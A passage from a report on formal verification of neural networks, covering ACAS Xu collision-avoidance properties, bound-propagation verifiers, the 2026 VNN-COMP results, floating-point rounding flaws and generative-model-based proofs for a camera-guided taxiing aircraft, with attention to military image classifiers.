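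In about ten days of computing, Katz and colleagues obtained 130 proofs and 36 refutations, with 5 questions left unanswered. Property 6 alone took 50 hours on a single network. Property 7, which covers the networks' whole range of distances, angles and speeds, went unanswered, and they attribute this to the size of that region and to the particular network. Size also affected computing time in a test of local robustness. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the input values would alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

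The refutations led to two different responses. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and changed their minds about the property. The verifier's result was correct, but the specification was stricter than necessary. This is a validation error, like the short running time an engineer might have assumed for Patriot's clock, although this one erred on the side of caution and wasted only some computing time.

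A refutation is also easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the scores. A proof depends on the verifier being correct, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier does not strictly guarantee soundness, because its arithmetic involves rounding.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most leading tools now begin with a quick estimate of the network's outputs and split the problem only where the estimate is too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main methods in order of precision.

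Interval bounds are the ranges from the first attempt above. For each node, the tool takes the lowest and highest values of its inputs, multiplies them by the weights (swapping low and high where a weight is negative) and passes on the results. This is fast, but the error builds up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated the final bounds of small digit-classifying networks in two ways, one of which used intervals for some of the inner nodes. The two sets of bounds differed by 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer network.

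Linear bounds keep track of the input. If a node's sum s can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The ReLU's bent line now lies between two straight ones, and straight lines can be added together without forgetting x. In the two-node example, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2 and the one for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. Their sum is exactly 1, because x cancels out. This proves that y ≤ 1.5 without any splitting.

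A slightly different network shows where linear bounds fall short. Let

w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

with x again between −1 and 1, and try to prove that w ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5. Interval bounds give w ≤ 1. For linear bounds, the tool takes the upper line for the first node and subtracts a lower line for the second:

w ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5).

The bound is 1 with a slope of λ = 0, 1.5 with λ = 1, and 0.75 with the best choice, λ = 0.5. That improves on the interval bound but is still not enough for a proof.

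The tool therefore splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both nodes are inactive and w is 0. For x ≥ 0, the first node equals x, and with λ = 1 the bound becomes x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so one split is enough to prove the property. In a larger network, the tool repeats this procedure, called branch and bound. It discards every part in which the bounds prove the property and splits the remaining parts again, until none are left, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

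The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) in small increments, much as training adjusts weights, and uses a second set of adjustable numbers (β) to include the effect of each split in the bounds. It can then evaluate thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the latest results for ACAS Xu in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186: α,β-CROWN, the French tool PyRAT, and Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Each tool proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. PyRAT took between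 1 and 3 seconds on each of the first 45 questions in the published results, all of which are proofs. Reluplex had averaged almost three hours per proof of property 1.

Part of this gain comes from faster hardware, but the methods matter too. The tool nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, answered 183 questions correctly. SuperSimple, which its developer limited to linear bounds and a quick search for counterexamples, without branching, answered 92. About half of the questions therefore need more than these methods.

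Verifying one network quickly does not guarantee a fast result on another that behaves identically. One benchmark in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites networks, including ACAS Xu networks, so that they compute the same function but have more nodes that can be either active or inactive. The extra nodes make the proof harder.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

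All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single answer to a single input. The aircraft's safety depends on the closed loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, the distance and angles change, and the network receives new inputs. Bollig notes that requirements for controllers usually combine arithmetic with time, for instance that a value may reach a critical threshold only if it soon falls back below it. Open-loop properties cannot express requirements of this kind.

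A network could satisfy Property 3 even if it gave its first warning when the aircraft were 1,800 feet apart, which would be far too late. At the lowest speeds the property allows, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 1,940 feet per second and would meet in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would also satisfy the property, but the aircraft would keep flying more or less straight ahead.

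A proof about the whole encounter needs an invariant, like the proofs about ordinary programs. Let s be the state of the encounter (positions, headings, speeds and the previous advisory), N(s) the network's advisory, and F(s, a) the state one time step after the aircraft receives advisory a. The task is to find a set S of states such that

- every permitted starting state is in S
- no state in S is a collision
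- for every s in S, the next state F(s, N(s)) is also in S.

If such a set exists, the aircraft never collide, however long the encounter lasts. The third condition, forward invariance, is the difficult one. In ACAS Xu it must hold as control passes between 45 networks, because each advisory helps determine which network runs next. Proving it also requires a model of how both aircraft move, which was not needed to check the ten properties.

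Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight. When they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found encounters that also ended in a collision in the original system, which is not divided into cells.

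These collisions occur even though properties 3 and 4 hold on every network that Reluplex checked them on. Each proof is correct for its region, but together they do not cover the sequence of advisories that leads to the collision. The favourable assumptions strengthen the result, because better sensors or closer compliance with advisories could not have prevented these collisions. However, the result applies to an early prototype and provides little evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

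Closed-loop verification has progressed since then, mostly on small systems. Developers can combine the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into one network. Forward invariance then becomes a question about a single input and output, which ordinary verifiers can handle. The competition's cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers, with another network, the safety certificate, defining the set S. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools resolved all 12 questions in 2026, proving six properties and refuting six.

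Another benchmark tests whether a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions returns to a stable state. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and the next best solved nine. A small neural network stands in for the quadrotor's equations of motion, so a proof applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that this approximation is accurate. Other tools, such as the Technical University of Munich's CORA, calculate every state that a controlled vehicle can reach within a limited time. This can show that a car keeps its distance for the next few seconds, but not what happens afterwards. The competition's main ACAS Xu benchmark still consists of the ten open-loop properties.

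### Why this case is favourable

ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can practically split the input ranges instead of the nodes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe this strategy as well suited to such control tasks. Halving all five ranges once gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller problems. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, and halving each of their ranges once would give 2¹⁰²⁴ problems, far more than the number of sign patterns in an ACAS Xu network.

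Each input is also a measured quantity, so limits such as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" describe real situations, and a pilot or an air-traffic engineer can judge whether they make sense. Limits on pixel values do not describe a recognisable set of situations, because the brightness of pixel 517 has no such meaning by itself. This advantage depends on the sensors. If the radar reports 2,500 feet when the intruder is 1,700 feet away, property 3 does not apply to the input the network receives.

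The greatest advantage is the lookup table, which gives the right answer. When a network and the table disagree, as in property 8, engineers know which one to correct. Bollig points out that if somebody could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, there would probably be no need for a neural network. The developers of ACAS Xu already had the answers in the table and needed a network only to save memory. But the table is itself a product of modelling, so agreement with it does not prove that an advisory is safe.

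A network that identified threats from radar tracks would share the first two advantages but not the third. To prove that it outputs "missile" for every missile, engineers would need a precise description that covers all missile tracks and excludes all friendly aircraft. Patriot's written criteria did not provide one.

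## The 2026 verification competition: what can be proved about image classifiers

VNN-COMP, the competition that uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark, also tests verifiers on networks that read camera images. It has run every year since 2020. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The tools proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but nearly every property they proved about images concerns very small changes to one known picture.

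### Rules and scoring

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. For each instance, a tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and supply a counterexample, or give no answer. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers that cost the same to rent.

A correct verdict earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150 points. One mistake therefore cancels 15 correct verdicts. If a tool guesses and is right with probability p, it gains on average only when

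10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 93.75%.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When one tool claims a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the property, the claimed proof was wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim of proof goes unnoticed and earns 10 points.

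### Local robustness

Most of the image benchmarks ask about local robustness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, give a standard definition. Let x₀ be an image whose values all lie between 0 and 1, let yᵢ(x) be the network's score for class i on an image x, and let t be the class that gets the highest score for x₀. The margin of an image x is

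L(x) = yₜ(x) − (the highest score among the other classes).

Ignoring ties, the margin L(x) is positive exactly when the network labels x as t. The network is locally robust at x₀ for a distance ε if L(x) > 0 for every image x whose values lie between 0 and 1 and each differ from the corresponding value of x₀ by at most ε.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). With ε = 1/255, each value can rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same. That gives up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different images, all of which would look the same to a person.

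A very simple network shows why random testing can miss a failure within this set. Suppose the margin is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If an opponent changes each value by 1/255 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by

3,072 × 0.05 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.60.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 0.01. If the original image has a margin of 0.3, a tester could try a million random variations without seeing the label change, even though some variation would change it. A verifier finds that variation with one subtraction. In a deep network, the effective weights change as ReLU nodes switch on and off, so the verifier needs linear bounds and branch and bound instead.

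### Large networks and small changes

The winner in 2026, as in 2025, was α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues give its results for each benchmark, including these five with image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
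| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16, a well-known classifier of photographs, is about as large as the computer-vision models that the Department of Defense describes as having hundreds of millions of parameters. Size alone therefore does not rule out a proof. But the properties vary widely in difficulty. Some allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 values of the image. If only one value can change, the possible images form a line, and few of the network's nodes are likely to switch between active and inactive along it. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many nodes can switch than on how many parameters the network has. α,β-CROWN settled 15 of the 18 instances in 9 to 26 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three.

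The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unresolved. A transformer combines information from different patches of an image, using weights that it computes from the image itself. It therefore multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such a product are loose. If u and v each range from 0 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on uv allow any value from 0 to 0.5 when u and v are both 0.5, although the true product is 0.25.

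The benchmark's designers had already made these transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and label only 60% and 62% of the unaltered images correctly. The property allows each input value to change by up to 1/255.

The traffic-sign networks are accurate on ordinary photographs but vulnerable to small, deliberate changes. Their designers restricted weights, activations or both to 1 and −1 so that the networks could run on small computers in vehicles. One of the three networks correctly labels 96% of German test signs. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

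The designers selected the instances to test verifiers, so the proportions in the table do not show how robust such networks usually are. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, they left out images that a basic method could verify. For the transformers, they also left out images for which a standard attack had found a counterexample, which explains the zero in the "refuted" column.

### How many test images can be certified

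Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers trained specifically for robustness, using the full test set of 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66% of the images, the verifier proved that the network would still give the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. Researchers call this 66% the network's certified accuracy.

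For networks of the same design, training for changes of up to 8/255, only 3% of the brightness range, lowered accuracy on unaltered images to about 57%. Certified accuracy was about 35%. Networks with wider layers could be harder to verify. For one of them, 14% of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that small changes to the image would not alter the label. Each proof covers only one test image and the images very close to it, so the next image from the sensor will almost certainly not be covered by any of them. The percentage applies to new images only if they resemble the test set. Distribution shift therefore undermines certified accuracy just as it undermines ordinary accuracy.

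An operator could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, α,β-CROWN often took 20 to 40 seconds per image, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Even if the verifier finished quickly, the crew would learn only that slightly different images would get the same label.

### Progress since 2025 and a verifier written with AI

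*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a smaller event. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew, and there were 25 benchmarks, compared with 30 in 2026. VGG-16 was in the extended track in 2025, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants want in the main competition. It moved to the regular track in 2026, which suggests that more teams now consider a network of that size a reasonable test, although only four tools solved any of its instances.

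The final scores do not measure progress from year to year. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportion of that, so the winner gets 100 whether it solved every instance or only a few. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks that track progress over time. Studies of particular tasks give more direct evidence of faster methods. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers reported a way to discard parts of the input set that no longer need checking, which cut the total running time by more than half in verifying the stability of neural-network controllers.

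Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier from Stony Brook University, came second in its first year. It scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances and received no penalties. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, used Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. Both also worked on nnenum, an older tool that came eleventh with 489.3 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nnenum runs without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks, but it suggests that people who already know the field can now build a leading verifier much faster than before.

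Vibecheck mostly combines published methods, and its developers say only that one component may be new. The AI assistant reduced the effort needed for the engineering, which includes supporting each type of layer, writing fast code for graphics processors and finding good combinations of methods. Many techniques used to remain research prototypes because this work took so much effort. If it becomes easy, a defence ministry could commission a verifier for the exact network in its command system, or a second verifier to check the first.

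Katz and colleagues showed that deciding such properties is NP-complete, so some instances will probably remain impractical to solve however well people write the tools. Easier engineering does not change that, and it does not supply a missing specification. It also creates a new concern, because a ministry might have to rely on a large program that no person has read closely. Vibecheck's clean record is good evidence of its quality, but the competition catches a false claim of proof only when somebody finds a counterexample.

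### Verdicts that are not proofs

SobolBox, another competitor, can report that a property holds without proving it. It samples a network's inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received points for 204 of them, and only two penalties. The competition awards points for correct verdicts however a tool reached them, so a tool's score alone does not establish that it proves anything.

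A result on the vision transformers is harder to interpret. The tool ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, typically after about one second each. α,β-CROWN proved only 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or a fault may make it accept every property. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution but does not establish which explanation is correct.

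Two benchmarks are designed to catch such faults. SAT ReLU turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks, using the same idea as the proof of NP-completeness. Its designer generated 50 solvable puzzles and 50 unsolvable ones, so the right answers are known. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples there, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7.

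NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on SoundnessBench and 86 on a benchmark of text classifiers. The organisers penalise missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of proof, so these figures do not show how often NeuralSAT certified something false. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid. Verifiers are complex programs with bugs, so a tool can give wrong results even when the method it implements is sound.

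The verifier ACT tests its own calculations by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every intermediate value falls within the bounds it calculated. A value outside those bounds reveals a bug, but finding no such value does not rule bugs out.

The verifier can also output a proof that a separate, much smaller program can check. For the network w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the property w ≤ 0.6, the proof would list the split at x = 0 and the slope used for each part. The checker would confirm that the two parts cover every permitted x and repeat a few additions. Buyers would need to trust only the checker, and it would matter much less whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. For now, the rules require evidence only for refutations.

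### Rounding in the deployed program

A correct proof can also fail to apply to the program in the weapon system. Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of operations therefore affects the network's scores, and different programs add the terms of the same weighted sum in different orders.

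Jia and Rinard used this to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier had certified. They trained networks for robustness on pictures of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their method has three steps:

1. They darken a photograph gradually until the verifier only just certifies the network as robust around it. A further reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the verifier reject it.
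2. They use the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance that has the smallest margin. In theory this margin is still positive, but it is tiny.
3. They add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image and run the actual program each time, until rounding errors push the margin below zero.

The result is an image that should not exist according to the verifier. Jia and Rinard found such images for five implementations of the same kind of layer, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. Rounding errors differed between the implementations, so they had to search for counterexamples in each one separately. A proof that covers a network on the developer's computer may therefore not cover it after the army installs new processors, even if the network's weights stay the same.

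This poses a limited danger when the network's images come from a camera. The random changes in the third step are about 20,000 times smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, so an opponent could hardly produce them by altering a vehicle's appearance. The affected images also lie at the edge of what the verifier can certify. The risk is greater if an opponent can send numbers directly to the network.

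The risk is greater still if the opponent supplied the network. Jia and Rinard also showed that someone who chooses a network's weights can exploit rounding errors to make CROWN, a bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on, give wrong results. A ministry that relied on such a verifier to accept outside networks could approve one whose weights were chosen to produce a false proof.

Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc fixes and call for verifiers that account for rounding both in their own calculations and in the deployed program, either exactly or by a safe overestimate. Another solution is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers, which avoids the problem. Checking the program's code directly is harder. Some general-purpose solvers can represent computer arithmetic exactly, but the verifiers in use in 2020 did not, because it was too slow. Researchers also had methods for analysing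 rounding in ordinary programs, but had not applied them to the millions of operations in a neural network.

PyRAT illustrates the conflict between speed and soundness under floating-point arithmetic. In 2025 its developers entered it on a machine without a GPU and said it maintained this soundness. In 2026 they used a machine with a GPU and claimed this soundness only for calculations on the CPU.

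Rounding also makes it harder to judge the tools' results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted changes. But a property can hold for changes of up to 1/255 and fail for slightly larger ones, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample can show that another tool's claimed proof was wrong. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool receives no penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the most borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the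 network. The rule makes the competition's verdicts repeatable but does not establish how the network will behave on other hardware.

### The school bus

Suppose all these problems were solved, and a perfect verifier could analyse the exact program in a command system. One thing its owner would want to prove is that no image showing a school bus gets the label "launcher". In symbols, for every image x in the set B,

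label(x) ≠ launcher,

where B contains all images that show a school bus. The verifier can handle the second part, which compares the network's scores. But it also needs a definition of B in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. School buses appear from every side, in rain, behind trees and at any size, and no list of conditions on brightness includes all these pictures and leaves out all pictures of lorries.

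Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a picture that somebody has already recognised. A tester can choose 10,000 photographs of school buses and try to prove that the label of each stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255. These proofs cover an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look like the original 10,000. If the bus moves one metre to the left, many pixels along its edges change by far more than 1/255, so the proofs don't cover the new picture.

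A network can be locally robust even when its label is wrong, so a verifier may well prove that it will keep calling a particular school bus a launcher after every small change to the image. A program that labels every image "lorry" is robust at every distance. Competition designers and testers can reduce this problem by including only images that the network labels correctly, as certified accuracy does, but then a person has to supply the right labels.

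A larger ε does not close the gap either. In a distant view, a launcher and a lorry may differ in only a few pixels. If ε is large enough to allow changes that turn one into the other, a good classifier should change its label, and a proof that the label stays the same would reveal a fault.

Some benchmarks define more physically realistic changes. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same label when the camera moves or turns slightly. Its designers calculate how bright or dark each pixel can become during the movement and give these limits to the verifier. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Other benchmarks use a second network to generate the images, so the proof depends on how well that network imitates a camera.

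A property that engineers can state may still leave out the error that matters. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a much reduced version of a well-known object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. The property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 instances. Each proof guarantees that a detected bus stays detected under those changes, but does not rule out a second box that labels the same bus "launcher".

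### Richer specification languages

One reply is that a better specification language would let engineers state more of what they want. The competition began using such a language, VNN-LIB 2.0, in 2026. Unlike its predecessor, VNN-LIB 2.0 can express properties that involve two networks, or two runs of the same network on different inputs. It also allows non-linear conditions and has a precisely defined grammar.

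This is a real gain for networks whose inputs are measured quantities. Suppose a network classifies radar tracks, and one input records whether the aircraft answered an IFF query. An engineer could require that an answer never makes a track look more hostile. For every combination z of speed, height, heading and the other inputs,

hostile score(z, answer) ≤ hostile score(z, no answer).

The property compares two runs of the network, so it can be stated without defining a hostile missile. Proving it would rule out one kind of dangerous behaviour for every possible track, though it would not have saved the Tornado, whose IFF was faulty.

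The competition offers some evidence that tools can handle such comparisons. Four benchmarks existed only in the new language. Judging by its name, one tests whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks consistently rise or fall as an input increases. Four tools refuted all 50 of its instances. Another apparently compares ACAS Xu networks with one another, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. The regular benchmarks all came in a version for the old language too, so none of them needed the new one.

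The school bus is a harder test. Engineers could now train a second network to recognise school buses and use it to define B. The specification would require that the first network not output "launcher" whenever the second gives "school bus" at least 90% confidence. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such a relationship between two networks, and a verifier can search for a counterexample.

The verifier would search every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which are meaningless noise. It might well return a speckled pattern that one network classifies as a bus and the other as a launcher. An engineer would dismiss this pattern as irrelevant, but excluding such patterns from the specification would require a definition of a real photograph. If the verifier instead proved the property, the proof would cover only the buses that the second network recognises. The engineers would still have to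 test that network on photographs of buses to find out how many it misses.

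## The taxiing aircraft: proofs that depend on a model of the camera

With a network that recognises school buses, the verifier must still search every possible pattern of pixels. With a network that generates pictures, it only has to consider the pictures that network can produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to prove that a camera-guided aircraft would stay on its runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz who developed Reluplex.) Although the property is about the aircraft's position, the proof depends on how well the generated pictures match those from the camera.

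### Replacing the camera with a network

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taxiing at 5 metres per second down a runway at Grant County International Airport. Software reduces each image from a camera on its right wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

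φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centre line and parallel to it therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards it.

It is easy to state in terms of p that the aircraft must stay on the runway. Nobody can state in terms of pixels which images look like a runway, so the researchers trained a second network to supply them:

1. They collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.
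2. They trained two networks against each other. A generator produced an image for a given p and θ, and a discriminator tried to tell its images from the simulator's.
3. They gave the generator two more inputs, z₁ and z₂, each between −1 and 1. These have no fixed meaning, but they allow different images for the same position and heading, for instance with or without a dash of the centre line in view.
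4. Most verifiers could not handle this generator's structure, so they trained a simpler ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 nodes to copy its images.
5. They joined the copy to the network that steers the aircraft.

The estimates used to compute the steering angle are now controller(generator(p, θ, z₁, z₂)). The image is an inner layer of this combined network, so the verifier has four input ranges to split instead of 128.

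### Proving where the aircraft goes

Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, they used bound propagation with branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They restricted z₁ and z₂ to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the full range.

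Two equations describe the aircraft's movement during a time step Δt, where v is its speed and L is the 5 metres between its front and back wheels:

new p = p + vΔt sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

Putting the extreme values for a cell into these equations gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state. The rectangle also contains some states the aircraft cannot reach, so the calculation is conservative.

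The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centre line. To prove that the aircraft stays between them, the researchers worked backwards from the cells beyond the edges, much as Bak and Tran later worked backwards from collisions, and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells cover the whole width of the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge with its nose pointing outwards. The analysis is inconclusive for these cells, although the aircraft probably has no time to turn back.

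The second property was that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. The calculation started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees and worked forwards. The set of possible cells shrank until, after 16 seconds, it stopped changing. The remaining small region around the centre line is an invariant set, which the ten properties of ACAS Xu do not provide. The calculation lets z₁ and z₂ change at every step, so the guarantee covers any sequence of generated images.

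### Which images the proof covers

Once p and θ are fixed, only two of the generator's input numbers can vary. Its images therefore form a two-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space, and almost every real image will lie at least slightly off that sheet. The researchers expected this and measured the gap. For each training image, they searched for the closest image the generator could produce and calculated the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could be one pixel changing from white to black. The same distance spread evenly over all 128 pixels would be a change of about 0.09 per pixel, or more than 20 of 256 brightness levels.

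They defined the generator's recall as the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one. The network they used had clearly higher recall than an alternative that had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. The worst match from the network they used was an image near the limit of the permitted positions and headings, with the edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

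Recall is a sensible way to choose between generators, but it is weak evidence that the proof applies to a real aircraft. The proof covers only images identical to generated ones, so an image that is merely close to one falls outside it. Engineers could try to prove the property for every image within a certain distance of a generated one, but the researchers left that to future work. They also measured recall on the generator's training images, which all came from one stretch of one simulated runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator might be unable to produce anything like a wet runway at dusk, and this would not lower the recall figure.

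The task also tolerates very coarse images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which studies the same taxiing system, reports that the original colour images are 200 by 360 pixels. Each image therefore has 216,000 values, while the verified network receives 128. A white line is still visible after this reduction, but a launcher and a lorry might well be indistinguishable.

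### A certificate for shifted data

More recent work tries to include distribution shift in the guarantee itself. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound on a network's average loss, where the loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for each answer:

loss on new data ≤ loss on old data + ρ × K.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones. K is an upper limit on how much the loss can change per unit of distance, and a verifier can calculate it from the weights. With an old loss of 5%, ρ = 0.05 and K = 2, the new loss would be at most 15%.

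The paper's assumption that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same is not enough to make the bound true. Consider a program that answers "lorry" to every image. Its output never changes, so K is 0, and according to the bound no shift can increase its loss. Suppose 95% of the old images showed lorries and 5% showed launchers, and the enemy then sends equal numbers of each. The program's loss rises from 5% to 50%, even though the correct answer for each image has not changed. The proof wrongly compares the losses on two different images as if both had the same correct answer.

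The bound does hold when each new image is an altered version of an old one and shows the same kind of object, for example when a new lens blurs everything slightly. But it still depends on ρ, which Gokavarapu and colleagues let the designer choose or estimate from samples. The designer can measure a lens's blur in advance, but not how much an enemy's future tarpaulins will change the images.

### When an opponent chooses the appearance

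A generator could in principle supply the missing definition of a school bus. It would turn inputs such as distance, viewing angle and height of the sun into an image of a bus, and the set B would be every image it can produce. The verifier could then search B for an image that the classifier labels "launcher". Nobody can write a specification of B directly, but testers can at least use new photographs to investigate how well the generator covers the appearance of real buses.

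On the runway, two physical quantities determine most of what the camera sees. The image of a vehicle also depends on its model, paint, load, dirt and damage, and on shadows, trees and whatever is parked beside it. If 20 numbers were enough to describe these factors, halving the range of each number three times would produce about a billion billion smaller problems, compared with 4,096 for the four inputs in the runway case.

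More computing power would not solve the problem of an opponent who tries to mislead the system. The taxiing aircraft has no such opponent, but an enemy with launchers to hide will look for an appearance that is missing from the training data, and therefore probably from the generator's range too. A proof that every generated launcher gets the label "launcher" would be least reliable against the enemies who try hardest to avoid that label.

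The opposite property, that no school bus gets the label "launcher", is more promising. Bus operators have no reason to disguise their buses, so the generator would only have to cover the ordinary variety among buses. The proof would still apply only to buses the generator can draw, and testers would have to find out how many real buses it misses.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

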